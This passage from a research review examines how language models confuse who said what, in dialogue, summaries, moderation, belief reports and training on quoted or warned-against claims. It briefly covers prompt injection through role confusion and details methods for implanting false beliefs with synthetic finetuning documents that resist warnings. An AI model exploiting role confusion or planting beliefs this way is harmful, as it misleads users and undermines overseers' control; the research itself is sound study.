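If the record had the message under "assistant", the message's style might explain why Claude would attribute it to Dwyer. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that internal measures of who a model takes to be speaking depend more on the text's style than on its role label. A model could therefore mistake a message written in a user's style for the user's, even if the record labels it correctly. The exact text sent to the model would show which label the message carried in a given incident, but a screenshot of the program doesn't include that text.

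### Software, length and later training

A fault in Claude Code can't be the general explanation, because in the studies of BlenderBot and the echoing customers, the researchers ran the conversations with their own programs. Those programs could also have had errors, but a labelling error would be unlikely to affect Gemini 2.5 Flash most of the time while leaving GPT-5 almost unaffected.

"Long context" covers at least two different problems. BlenderBot's character description fell outside the 128 tokens it could read, whereas a model that echoed while playing a customer still had its instructions in its context. Only Shuster and colleagues changed the amount of text a model could read while keeping the task the same, and the longer context alone didn't help. The reports about very long coding sessions come from people who remembered the times things went wrong. Long sessions also contain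 more messages, so they would have more mistakes even if the risk per message stayed the same.

Later training is a more plausible cause of echoing. Companies finetune their models to serve customers, and an agent that plays a customer has to take the opposite role. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, and they suggest that training data may favour the roles a business needs. But they tried 22 settings for the customer and only three for the seller, so the customers included weaker models. A fairer comparison would swap the same pair of models between the two roles. Comparing an assistant with the pretrained model it came from would also help.

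The researchers also tested medical consultations, where the two agents' roles are hard to confuse. Most models didn't echo there at all, and GPT-5 did so in only 2% of conversations. But clear roles didn't help the smaller Meta model, which echoed in 30% of consultations, compared with 11.5% of sales conversations.

### Training on named speakers

If missing speaker labels are part of the cause, models trained on labelled conversations should do better. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, came close to testing this with public meetings held on Zoom. Automatic transcripts usually label participants "Speaker_1" and "Speaker_2", and the numbers don't carry over from one meeting to the next. Numbering users separately in each forum thread has the same drawback.

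Zoom highlights the person who is talking and shows their name. Merrill and Srivastava wrote a program that read the highlighted name once a second and matched it to the transcript. They used it on three sets of recordings:

| Source | Meetings | Words |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia Court of Appeals | 10 | 193,712 |
| Albemarle County School Board, Virginia | 32 | 594,253 |
| Waipā District Council, New Zealand | 80 | 933,272 |

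People who checked samples confirmed that 98.5% of utterances had the right speaker name and that 95.3% of the links between recordings were correct.

The researchers then finetuned three large open models to write the next turn of a chosen participant. Each training example contained the preceding part of the meeting, with a name in front of every turn. The chosen participant's turns went in the "assistant" role and everybody else's in the "user" role, so on a board of seven, for example, only the names distinguished the other six members from one another.

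For comparison, they gave the original models, without finetuning, a description of the participant, sample quotations and a list of topics. They measured how well each model predicted the participant's real words (perplexity, where lower is better). They also had the models simulate whole meetings, then used classifiers to test whether each turn could pass for the intended participant's and whether that participant could be picked out of the whole group.

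| Model | Perplexity | Turns that passed for the participant's | Turns attributed to the right participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.40 → 13.52 | 26% → 51% | 16% → 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.06 → 8.52 | 38% → 58% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.27 → 8.51 | 33% → 56% | 15% → 31% |

Finetuning roughly halved perplexity and made many more turns plausible for the person who was supposed to be speaking. But the classifier (last column) still attributed over two-thirds of the turns to somebody else. Its gains of 7 to 16 percentage points are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, which comes from having only three sets of meetings.

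Merrill and Srivastava report a larger drop in perplexity, 67%, for models that also had tags for each turn's purpose, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. The tags had no consistent effect on how well the classifier identified the right participant. Its score rose slightly for Llama and Qwen but fell from 23% to 20% for GPT-OSS.

The researchers also compared the last tenth of each simulated meeting with the first, to see whether the participants became harder to tell apart. Without tags, attribution accuracy for the original GPT-OSS fell by 18 points over a meeting, and finetuning reduced the drop to 5. For Llama, finetuning increased the drop from 4 points to 9. Qwen's accuracy fell by 10 points before finetuning but rose by 10 after it.

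These scores measure whether a participant sounds right, but BlenderBot's problem was somewhat different. A simulated board member could use all her favourite phrases and still claim to represent a colleague's district, and neither classifier tests for that kind of mistake directly.

A larger problem for judging the effect of labels is that every finetuned model had the names. Finetuning on a person's own speeches would make a model sound more like that person even if the other speakers had no labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the names. Researchers could still use the recordings to test the effect of names by training the same model twice on the same meetings, once with the real names and once with numbers that restart at each meeting, and counting how often each version speaks as the wrong person.

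## Wrong speakers in summaries and answers, 2021 to now

A model that summarises a thread or answers questions about it is not one of the speakers, so it has no identity of its own to confuse with theirs. It can still name the wrong person, even when every label in the text is right. A summary of the bridge thread could go wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | Example | What the thread contains |
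|---|---|---|
| Swapped speakers | Ana says inspectors found rust in two cables. | Ben wrote this in reply to Ana. |
| A quoted view assigned to the person quoting it | Ben says the old bridge is safe. | Ben quoted Ana's sentence in order to deny it. |
| Wrong addressee | Dee agrees with Ben. | Dee was replying to Ana. |
| A reported view stated as fact | The council has replaced both cables. | Cy wrote this, and nobody confirmed it. |

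When a summary states someone's view as fact, the error is easy to overlook because the claim may well be true. It is still misattribution, because the summary leaves out a known speaker. If Cy is wrong about the cables, readers of the summary have no reason to doubt the claim.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call this error "viewpoint distortion". They had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators marked the errors. Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries, usually near the start. People often begin by explaining why they are asking, and the summaries stated these explanations as fact. For example, "Ana drives a van over the bridge every week" counts as an error unless the summary makes clear that Ana said so. This standard is strict, and Ramnath and colleagues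 accept that the distinction matters little in casual conversation. It matters more when a bank summarises a client's account of a dispute.

At most about 24% of the summaries swapped the speakers, since that figure also includes summaries that put turns in the wrong order. It is hard to think of an easier case than these conversations, which were short and had only two parties, labelled "Human" and "Assistant".

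A second model can't reliably catch these mistakes. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to detect swapped speakers, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a balanced accuracy of 73%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50%. On viewpoint distortion, GPT-5 scored 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 57%.

### Early work on email and forum summaries

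Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *EmailSum*, collected human-written summaries of 2,549 email threads and finetuned T5, an early language model, to write similar ones. The model's two most frequent errors were failing to identify the sender and receiver, and misunderstanding what the sender wanted. The threads averaged only 4.5 emails and 233 words, so their length does not explain these errors.

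The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, barely drops when a summary contains such errors. Its simplest version counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. If the human summary contains "Ana asks Ben to inspect the bridge" and the model writes "Ben asks Ana to inspect the bridge", the words are the same, so the score is perfect, just as it was for extracted pages with swapped names. Another version counts pairs of neighbouring words. The swap breaks three of the six pairs in that sentence, but a typical long summary in this collection has about 67 pairs, and the rest would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed poorly with human judgements, so a developer who relied on it could easily have missed the problem.

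*ConvoSumm* (2021) covers four kinds of online conversation. The people who wrote its summaries were told to name speakers only in email threads, which had fewer speakers. A summary that reads "some commenters think the bridge is safe" can't name the wrong person, but it also doesn't let a reader check who holds that view. A model trained on such summaries gets little practice at matching views to names.

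### Long threads, meetings and group chats

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on forums. It tested 18 models on complete threads from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and ChangeMyView, with the reply links written in, using 1,462 four-option multiple-choice questions. Half the threads were longer than about 73,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 63.0%, when prompted to rule out wrong options first. Five human readers averaged 72.4%. Careful people can probably do better, since the trained contributors who checked the draft questions matched the intended answer 91% of the time.

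Two groups of questions are close to speaker attribution. One is about how a reply relates to the post it answers, and the other is about one participant's position or behaviour across several comments. The table shows accuracy before and after Liu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | A reply and the post it answers | One participant across the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.2% → 71.9% | 54.1% → 65.6% |
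| GPT-5 | 68.5% → 80.9% | 63.8% → 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% → 69.7% | 45.9% → 56.9% |
| GLM-5 | 36.0% → 64.0% | 41.3% → 59.2% |

With reasoning, all four models did better on single replies than on following one person through a thread. This may be because speakers get harder to track over distance, or because the participant questions are harder for other reasons. A model can also answer wrongly without confusing speakers, for example by finding all of Ben's comments but misjudging whether he is being sarcastic.

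When Liu and colleagues pointed the models to the relevant part of the thread, average accuracy on all the questions rose from 43.9% to 55.0%. Failure to find the right comments therefore explained only some of the errors, and the models still often misread the comments they were pointed to.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks an assistant questions about a meeting transcript, learns which kinds of question produce bad answers, and asks more of those. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. About 16% of the failures were speaker misattributions. If each model got the same number of questions, about 1.6% of all answers named the wrong speaker.

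Ordinary users should see fewer of these errors, because the program deliberately searched for them. In a side-by-side comparison, it found failures about 2.5 times as often as random questions did. If speaker errors make up the same share of failures in both cases, which is a shaky assumption, dividing 1.6% by 2.5 gives a rate of roughly 0.6% for ordinary users. At that rate, a company whose staff asked 5,000 questions a day would get about 30 answers daily that credited something to the wrong colleague. The judge was also a language model, and about 15% of the failures it reported in a separate check were false alarms.

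Group chats can cause a problem much like the damage done by text extraction. An assistant that serves a team for months can't reread every message, so a memory system extracts facts from the chat and stores them. Developers designed most of these systems for a single user, so when two stored statements conflict, the system may treat the newer one as a correction and overwrite the older one. In the bridge thread, it could store "the bridge is safe" from Ana's post, then replace it after processing Ben's post. Someone who later asked what Ana thinks would get Ben's opinion or no answer.

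*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on artificial group chats. The best one answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search over the original messages answered 43.2%, more than the other four systems. The methods tested failed to find the necessary message for 41% to 79% of questions, and found it but still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. The paper concludes that the systems lose reply structure and information about speakers before the answering model receives any input.

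The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a simple search-based system had failed to answer. The comparison with keyword search is more informative, and it suggests that processing a conversation into facts often does more harm than good. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps the original messages alongside separate records for each person and for the group, so the system can check who wrote what when it answers later questions.

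### Using a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Ana uses the sentence "The old bridge is safe" to make a claim about the bridge. Ben mentions the same sentence to identify the claim he is about to reject. A summary that attributes the claim to Ben treats his mention as a use.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this distinction on counterspeech, posts that answer hateful or false claims and often repeat part of what they oppose. For example, one writer repeats the phrase "an experimental gene therapy" to explain that a COVID vaccine is not one. The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful words or mentioned them. GPT-4 was the most accurate overall, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23%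 of the replies to misinformation.

They then asked models to detect hate speech and misinformation, as a forum's moderation software might. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.5% of the others. Mistaking mentions for uses may have led to the wrong flags, but confusingly written posts could also have caused both mistakes.

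Particular words also affected the results a lot. Replies to misinformation were more likely to trigger a false alarm if they contained words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine", and less likely if they contained blunt words such as "fake" and "lies". Ben's "It is not" would be a fairly weak signal by comparison.

One result seems to go against the idea that quotation marks help. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and about 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put quotation marks around the worst language, which would explain the difference even if the marks themselves don't cause the flagging. The published percentages also imply a tiny sample, with about 20 replies containing quotation marks in the misinformation set and only seven in the hate speech set.

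Changing the prompt helped a good deal. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, added examples, and asked it to reason step by step. They also tried parts of this prompt separately:

| Prompt | Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged | Hate speech caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
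|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help with the distinction | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Examples only | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

The full prompt cut GPT-4's false alarms on replies to hate speech by more than four-fifths, but GPT-4 also missed slightly more actual hate speech. A few lines of instructions can't have taught it an entirely new skill, so it probably already had most of the ability but didn't use it without the instructions.

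Models newer than GPT-4 may separate use from mention much better, but they still react to surface words. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku model flagged harmless forum comments containing the word "you" more often than harmless comments without it, by 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points. The experiment didn't involve quotations, so it supports only the general worry that a model may judge a post by its vocabulary.

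### Reporting a belief that is false

To report Ana's view correctly, a model has to state it whether or not the bridge is safe. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark, which tests this in about the simplest way possible. Adapted to the bridge, one of its questions would read: "Ana believes that the old bridge is safe. Does Ana believe that the old bridge is safe?" The answer is yes, even if the bridge is unsafe. A first-person version replaces Ana with the user: "I believe that the old bridge is safe. Do I believe that the old bridge is safe?"

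When the belief was false, the 2024 models answered 80.7% of third-person questions and 54.4% of first-person questions correctly. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models scored 95% and 62.6%, respectively. On first-person questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

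R1 can copy a sentence, so its score of 14.4% needs another explanation. People rarely ask what they themselves believe, so a model may take "Do I believe that?" as a request to check the claim. If so, the first-person results reflect a habit of correcting users more than an inability to represent their beliefs. The habit could still cause harm when a chatbot has to record a user's position, for instance in a medical history.

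The third-person score of 95% is more relevant to forum threads, but it is only partly reassuring because the name and the belief appeared in the sentence directly before the question, with no other speakers or quotations.

Following nested quotes is closer to tracking what one person thinks another believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests this with stories in which one character has a false belief and another knows the truth. The model has to say what the second character thinks the first believes. Models with only pretraining gave the true state of affairs instead, at every size up to 32 billion parameters. Models finetuned to follow instructions passed at about 7 billion parameters and above, and the largest made no errors. According to the paper, the pretrained models may compute the right belief without expressing it in their answers.

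Conversations are harder than these stories. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, gives models small talk in which someone leaves for a while and misses new information. The models are then asked what each participant believes. *Frontier models still lag behind humans*, a LessWrong post, reports a rerun of part of the benchmark on recent models, which had improved substantially but still did worse than people.

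### Quotations without labels, and recordings

In a labelled thread, a model can copy the speaker's name from the text, but in quote attribution it must work out who said a quoted line when the name may not be next to it. *Who Said What* (Zhong, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the known methods on all the available English and Chinese datasets. Researchers had rarely compared them on the same data before. CEQA was the best of the systems trained specifically for the task. ChatGPT, with only four worked examples in its prompt, matched or beat the specialised systems on some of the datasets. General models were therefore already competitive at quote attribution in 2024, at least on the kinds of text those datasets cover.

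In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech models identify speakers by voice or by what each person would plausibly say. They took recordings of several people talking and replaced one sentence with a copy in another participant's voice. The words stayed the same, but the right answer to a question about the speakers changed. A model that relies only on plausibility gives the same answer to both recordings, so it must get one wrong. They found that most of the 20 models they tested often relied on plausibility. The models also varied widely at matching a sentence to one of five voices, with Gemini 3.1 Pro right 94.1% of the time and the best existing open model right 45.0% of the time.

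The same method would work on text. A tester could swap Ana's and Ben's names throughout the thread, ask who thinks the bridge is safe, and see whether the answer changes too. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with wrong speaker tags, and the drop in accuracy shows that their model did not rely on content alone.

A meeting assistant may also start from a transcript that is already wrong. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, point out that a misattributed word can attach a promise to someone who never made it, while a missing word leaves a gap. They scored transcription systems on whether each person kept the same identity across recordings. The best system, made by their own company, averaged about 47 errors per 100 words, and the next best averaged about 55. These totals include misheard and missing words, and some of the recordings were deliberately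 noisy or came from dinner parties. But the error rates are high enough that an assistant could read a transcript perfectly and still attribute a statement to the wrong person.

### Views that a model attributes from memory

All these tests give the model a conversation, story or recording to work from. A model can also attribute a view to a real person from memory. If someone asks what a well-known programmer thinks of a new language, the model might describe an opinion that the programmer never expressed. The reader then has no source to check the answer against, as they would with a summary of a thread.

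A model could copy every name correctly from a thread in its prompt and still invent opinions for people it knows only from training, so high scores on summaries would not rule this out. Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in training data suggests that some invention is likely.

Forum text could plausibly worsen the problem. If the programmer's defenders quote a critic, and a scraper removes the quote marks and the critic's name, a model might associate the criticism with the programmer's side.

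None of the experiments above traces a false attribution to a forum page. That would require a model with public training data, such as one trained on Dolma, and a reliable record of what the misrepresented person has said. Researchers could then search the data for pages that give the false view under that person's name. Finding one would still not prove that it caused the error, since the model might have invented the same view without it. To test that, they would have to retrain the model with the page corrected and ask the same question.

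## What models learn from attributed and misattributed statements, 2022 to now

Suppose a language model trains on a damaged forum thread that attributes Ana's statement "The old bridge is safe" to Ben. The model might learn, falsely, that Ben believes the bridge is safe. It might also become more likely to call the bridge safe when asked for its own answer. If only the second happened, the misattribution would hardly matter, because the statement would have had the same effect under Ana's name.

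Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on forum text with the right names to one trained on the same text with wrong names. The nearest experiment is a small one in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), which trained models on conversations with and without speaker labels. Removing the labels made the models worse at grammar but had no apparent effect on their knowledge of word meanings. The experiment didn't swap any labels, and neither the grammar test nor the word-meaning test involved who said what.

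### The same thoughts under another name

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether a model attributes a belief to the speaker or adopts it, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They finetuned models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. They then gave each model new situations with six possible replies, one for each of six beliefs, and recorded which reply had the highest probability. Before training, the reply matching a given belief ranked first 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance.

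The researchers also presented the same sentences to three of the models in four different ways. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of replies that matched the trained belief, for kinds of questions the training data didn't cover.

| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
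| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

When the thoughts were attributed to Sam, 75% to 81% of the effect on the model's own answers remained. Training a model on Sam's thoughts shifted its judgements about Sam more than its judgements about itself, and training it on its own replies did the reverse. But the differences were only a few points, and judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, shifted nearly as much.

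One reason may be that nobody in the training data disagreed with Sam. When the data contains only one point of view, the speaker's name does little to help a model predict the text. In the bridge thread, Ana and Ben contradict each other, so their names help predict what comes next, and a model might tie each view more closely to its speaker. The four presentations also differed in format, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the first two rows is due to Sam's name.

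In another experiment, closer to a record containing misattributed statements, Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies with neutral ones or with replies that expressed a different belief. The replies expressing a different belief weakened the model's preference for the intended belief more, by 6.2 points. Opponents' statements misattributed to a speaker should similarly do more harm than an equal amount of misattributed small talk.

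### Training on claims labelled as false

Wu and colleagues never told a model that Sam was wrong. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with false claims in *Negation Neglect*, and the models learned the claims anyway.

Mayne and colleagues invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each one, a language model wrote thousands of varied documents that treated the claim as true. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, reports about 10,000 documents per claim, some of them imitation Reddit threads. Mayne and colleagues then put several sentences of warning before and after each document. One warning described the scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stronger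 version, they also put warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

In the main experiment, the researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four types. Some were open-ended, and others tested whether the model would hold to the claim under pressure. The belief rate is the share of questions that the model answered as if the claim were true.

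| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings reduced the effect of finetuning by only about 4%. The model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt, so it could interpret the warnings. Repeating them around every relevant sentence made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

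The researchers tried four other labels, including one that called the claims fictional and one that gave them a 3% chance of being true. With each label, the smaller Qwen model's belief rate still rose from 12.0% to above 97%.

Two changes to the text did lower the belief rate. It was 39.9% when the documents also gave the true version, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race. When new documents put the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked openly but still filled in "dentist" when given a sentence with his job left blank, probably because the name and the word had appeared together so often in training.

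Warnings in the training data did not always stop models from learning bad behaviour. The researchers trained models on chats in which an assistant behaved badly, each beginning with a note that models should not respond like this. One Qwen model picked up the behaviour at roughly the same rate as it did without the notes, though some other models did not.

Penman found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. After finetuning, 22% of its answers treated the Sheeran story as false, whether or not the documents included warnings. For the dentist, the figure was 0% with warnings and 30% without.

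### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours a solution in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they finetuned a model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated warnings that the claim was false, and added 150 questions whose answers did not support it. The model learned to deny the eruption. It also predicted documents of this kind as well as a model trained without the extra questions, so believing the claim gave no advantage in prediction. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim quickly rose. A network can learn both the text and the warning, but further training moves it away from that solution, and the researchers don't know why.

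A short experiment left out of the paper may be more useful for understanding forums. Each training example had a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and a full document as the assistant's reply. The model was trained to predict the document but not the paragraph, and it did not come to believe the claim at all. This may be because the model could use the claim in its context to predict the document, without storing the claim in its weights.

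If that explanation is right, what a model learns from a quotation depends on whether the original post appears with it. When Ana's post appears above Ben's, the model can predict the quoted sentence by copying it, so training on Ben's post does little to make the model store the sentence again. The model would still learn the claim from Ana's own post, but under her name. If Ben's post appears alone, as it would in Dolma, the model has to predict Ana's sentence without an earlier copy to draw on.

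A model can also learn a claim together with its status. Penman trained small extra networks, which he calls Goggles, to alter the updates that finetuning makes to a model. With Goggles, Qwen3-8B learned documents that had no warnings and treated their content as false in about 91% of answers. Another version taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When that model rejected claims about the dentist, it named Redwood as the source in 79% of its answers, and it never mentioned Redwood in answers to unrelated questions. So a model can store where a claim came from, although ordinary finetuning on text with warnings doesn't make it do so. The method needs about 190 hours of processor time for each kind of label, and Penman has tried it only on this one small model.

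### A rebuttal that quotes its target

There are two ways for Ben to disagree with Ana:

```
> The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

```
The old bridge is not safe. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
```

The first form states the claim in full and denies it in a separate sentence, much like the documents with warnings. The second puts the denial inside the claim, which models learned correctly. Forum software encourages the first form, and people on debating sites quote to disagree more often than to agree. Ben also gives a reason, which may help, as naming the real winner did, though naming the winner still left a belief rate of about 40%.

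Preserving the quote marks may therefore not be enough. A model trained on Ben's post intact could still become more inclined to call the bridge safe. Mayne and colleagues didn't test whether it would also attribute that claim to Ben. Their rough early tests on retracted scientific papers suggest that a model can do one without the other. In some cases, a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper. This evidence is weak because the model might have learned the finding from copies without the retraction notice.

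A forum thread in pretraining differs from these documents in several ways, most of which should weaken the effect. First, forum remarks are repeated far less. Most appear once, plus a few quoted copies. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied the method that Mayne and colleagues adapted. They start with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, then have a model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that support the claim. The false belief typically appears after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

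The documents also agree with one another about everything except the warnings, whereas a forum thread includes opponents who give their own reasons and details. The *Negation Neglect* team recalls an unpublished run in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. Forum posts about a popular myth may contain a similar mix, with many denying it in their own words.

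Pretraining also mixes a thread with vast amounts of other text. Models can identify Harry Potter as fictional even though the novels don't include a reminder on every page. Many other texts do describe it as fictional, so it is impossible to tell whether models learned this from cues in the novels. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have been trained on too few documents with such warnings to learn how to use them. A small attempt to teach a model this, using other claims, had mixed or negative results, and nobody has tried it at the scale of pretraining.

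### Learning which sources to trust

Finetuned models may ignore a warning in plain words, but they can learn that some labels come with reliable information. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with made-up names for famous people. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. With the first tag, the definition always fitted the answers (xyz was a queen). With the second, it never did.
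2. The model trained on definitions of new names, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

After the second stage, the model was better at answering questions about new names whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. All the definitions in this stage were correct, so the only difference was what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically clear. It was first noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

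When each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true or false only 95% of the time, the model still relied more on false definitions with the trusted tag than on true ones with the distrusted tag. If the same happened with forum data, a model could give a mistake more weight because it was misattributed to a careful poster.

The effect also depended on the tag's position. It was clear when the tag came before the famous person's name, but when the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared on one test and was weaker on another. If this carries over to forums, "Ana wrote:" above a comment should be more useful than a signature below it, as on Wikipedia's talk pages.

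Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to tell which tag a name's definition had carried. With the standard word order, the classifier failed. So the tag had affected how much the model learned from a definition, but the model apparently kept no accessible record of which tag it was. Similarly, a model could learn more from Ana's statements than from Ben's and still be unable to identify which of them made the statement about the bridge.

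In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how this kind of trust could spread to new subjects. They propose that models group speakers who share beliefs and style, and treat reliable speakers as one type. To test this, they invented arithmetic symbols, each with a correct and an incorrect meaning, and trained a tiny network on sums by several speakers. Each sum began with a token naming its speaker, and some speakers were nearly always right while others were nearly always wrong.

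They then tested how the network predicted a speaker's use of a symbol that this speaker had never used in training. If the data contained a group of consistently reliable speakers, the network predicted that a reliable speaker would also be right about the new symbol. If each speaker was right about a different set of symbols, its predictions were erratic, and it predicted that even the most reliable speaker would be wrong. Misattribution could push real data towards the second case, because swapping statements between careful and careless posters makes both look right about some things and wrong about others.

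Joshi and colleagues could read both the correct and the incorrect answer from this network's internal state, whoever the speaker was. The speaker seems to have determined which answer the network gave. They point out that real text has no token identifying the speaker, so a language model has to infer the speaker from the writing.

Ordinary signs of authority seem to have much less effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, believable but invented, or absent. None of these changes affected how firmly models believed the false claims. This is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, because their model had thousands of examples showing that one tag went with correct answers, whereas a famous name in a synthetic document had no such record of being right about this kind of claim. A forum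 username might acquire such a record if its owner posts a lot, but most people don't post that much.

### Teaching a model to name its source

Models learn to rely on a source more easily than they learn to cite it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people, each with an identifier. They then used half of the documents to finetune the model to answer questions and cite the document behind each answer, and tested it on the other half.

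The position of the identifier made a great difference. Putting it once at the beginning or end of a document gave poor results, because the model learned to link the identifier to the whole document, while the test required linking it to one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this. When the model got an answer right, its first choice of document was also right 47.3% of the time. That is impressive with so many documents to choose from, but the model still cited the wrong one in more than half of these cases.

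Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative was to put the identifier once at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This gave reasonable results and harmed the model's English less, but made answers longer. Documents with more facts were harder to cite under either method, and both methods depended on training with several shuffled copies of each document.

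A forum usually gives the poster's name once, at the top of the post. That may be enough for a post as short as Dee's, but these results suggest that a model will struggle to connect the name to a remark in the middle of a long post. Quotations make this harder because the name nearest the remark may belong to someone else.

Khalifa and colleagues encountered a form of misattribution in early trials. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. When the model could attend to neighbouring documents while learning a document's identifier, it linked the identifier to facts from those other documents, which severely hurt its citations. Blocking attention between documents fixed the problem. The same fix won't work inside a thread, because a reply makes sense only alongside the post it answers.

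### Web addresses in pretraining

The experiments so far used finetuning, toy networks or invented facts. There is also evidence from pretraining on real web pages, though the labels identify websites instead of people. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page. The model could use the name but was not trained to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

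A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The gain is modest and comes from single training runs, but it also appeared in models of other sizes and with other collections of web text.

The model also behaved differently depending on the web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. When the researchers kept the addresses until the end of training, part of what the model knew depended on them, and its average score without them was only 50.3%.

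Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well, so the label helped only by grouping pages from one source. An invented username that stays with a poster across a forum should therefore be as useful as the real one, but numbers that restart in each thread would lose this benefit.

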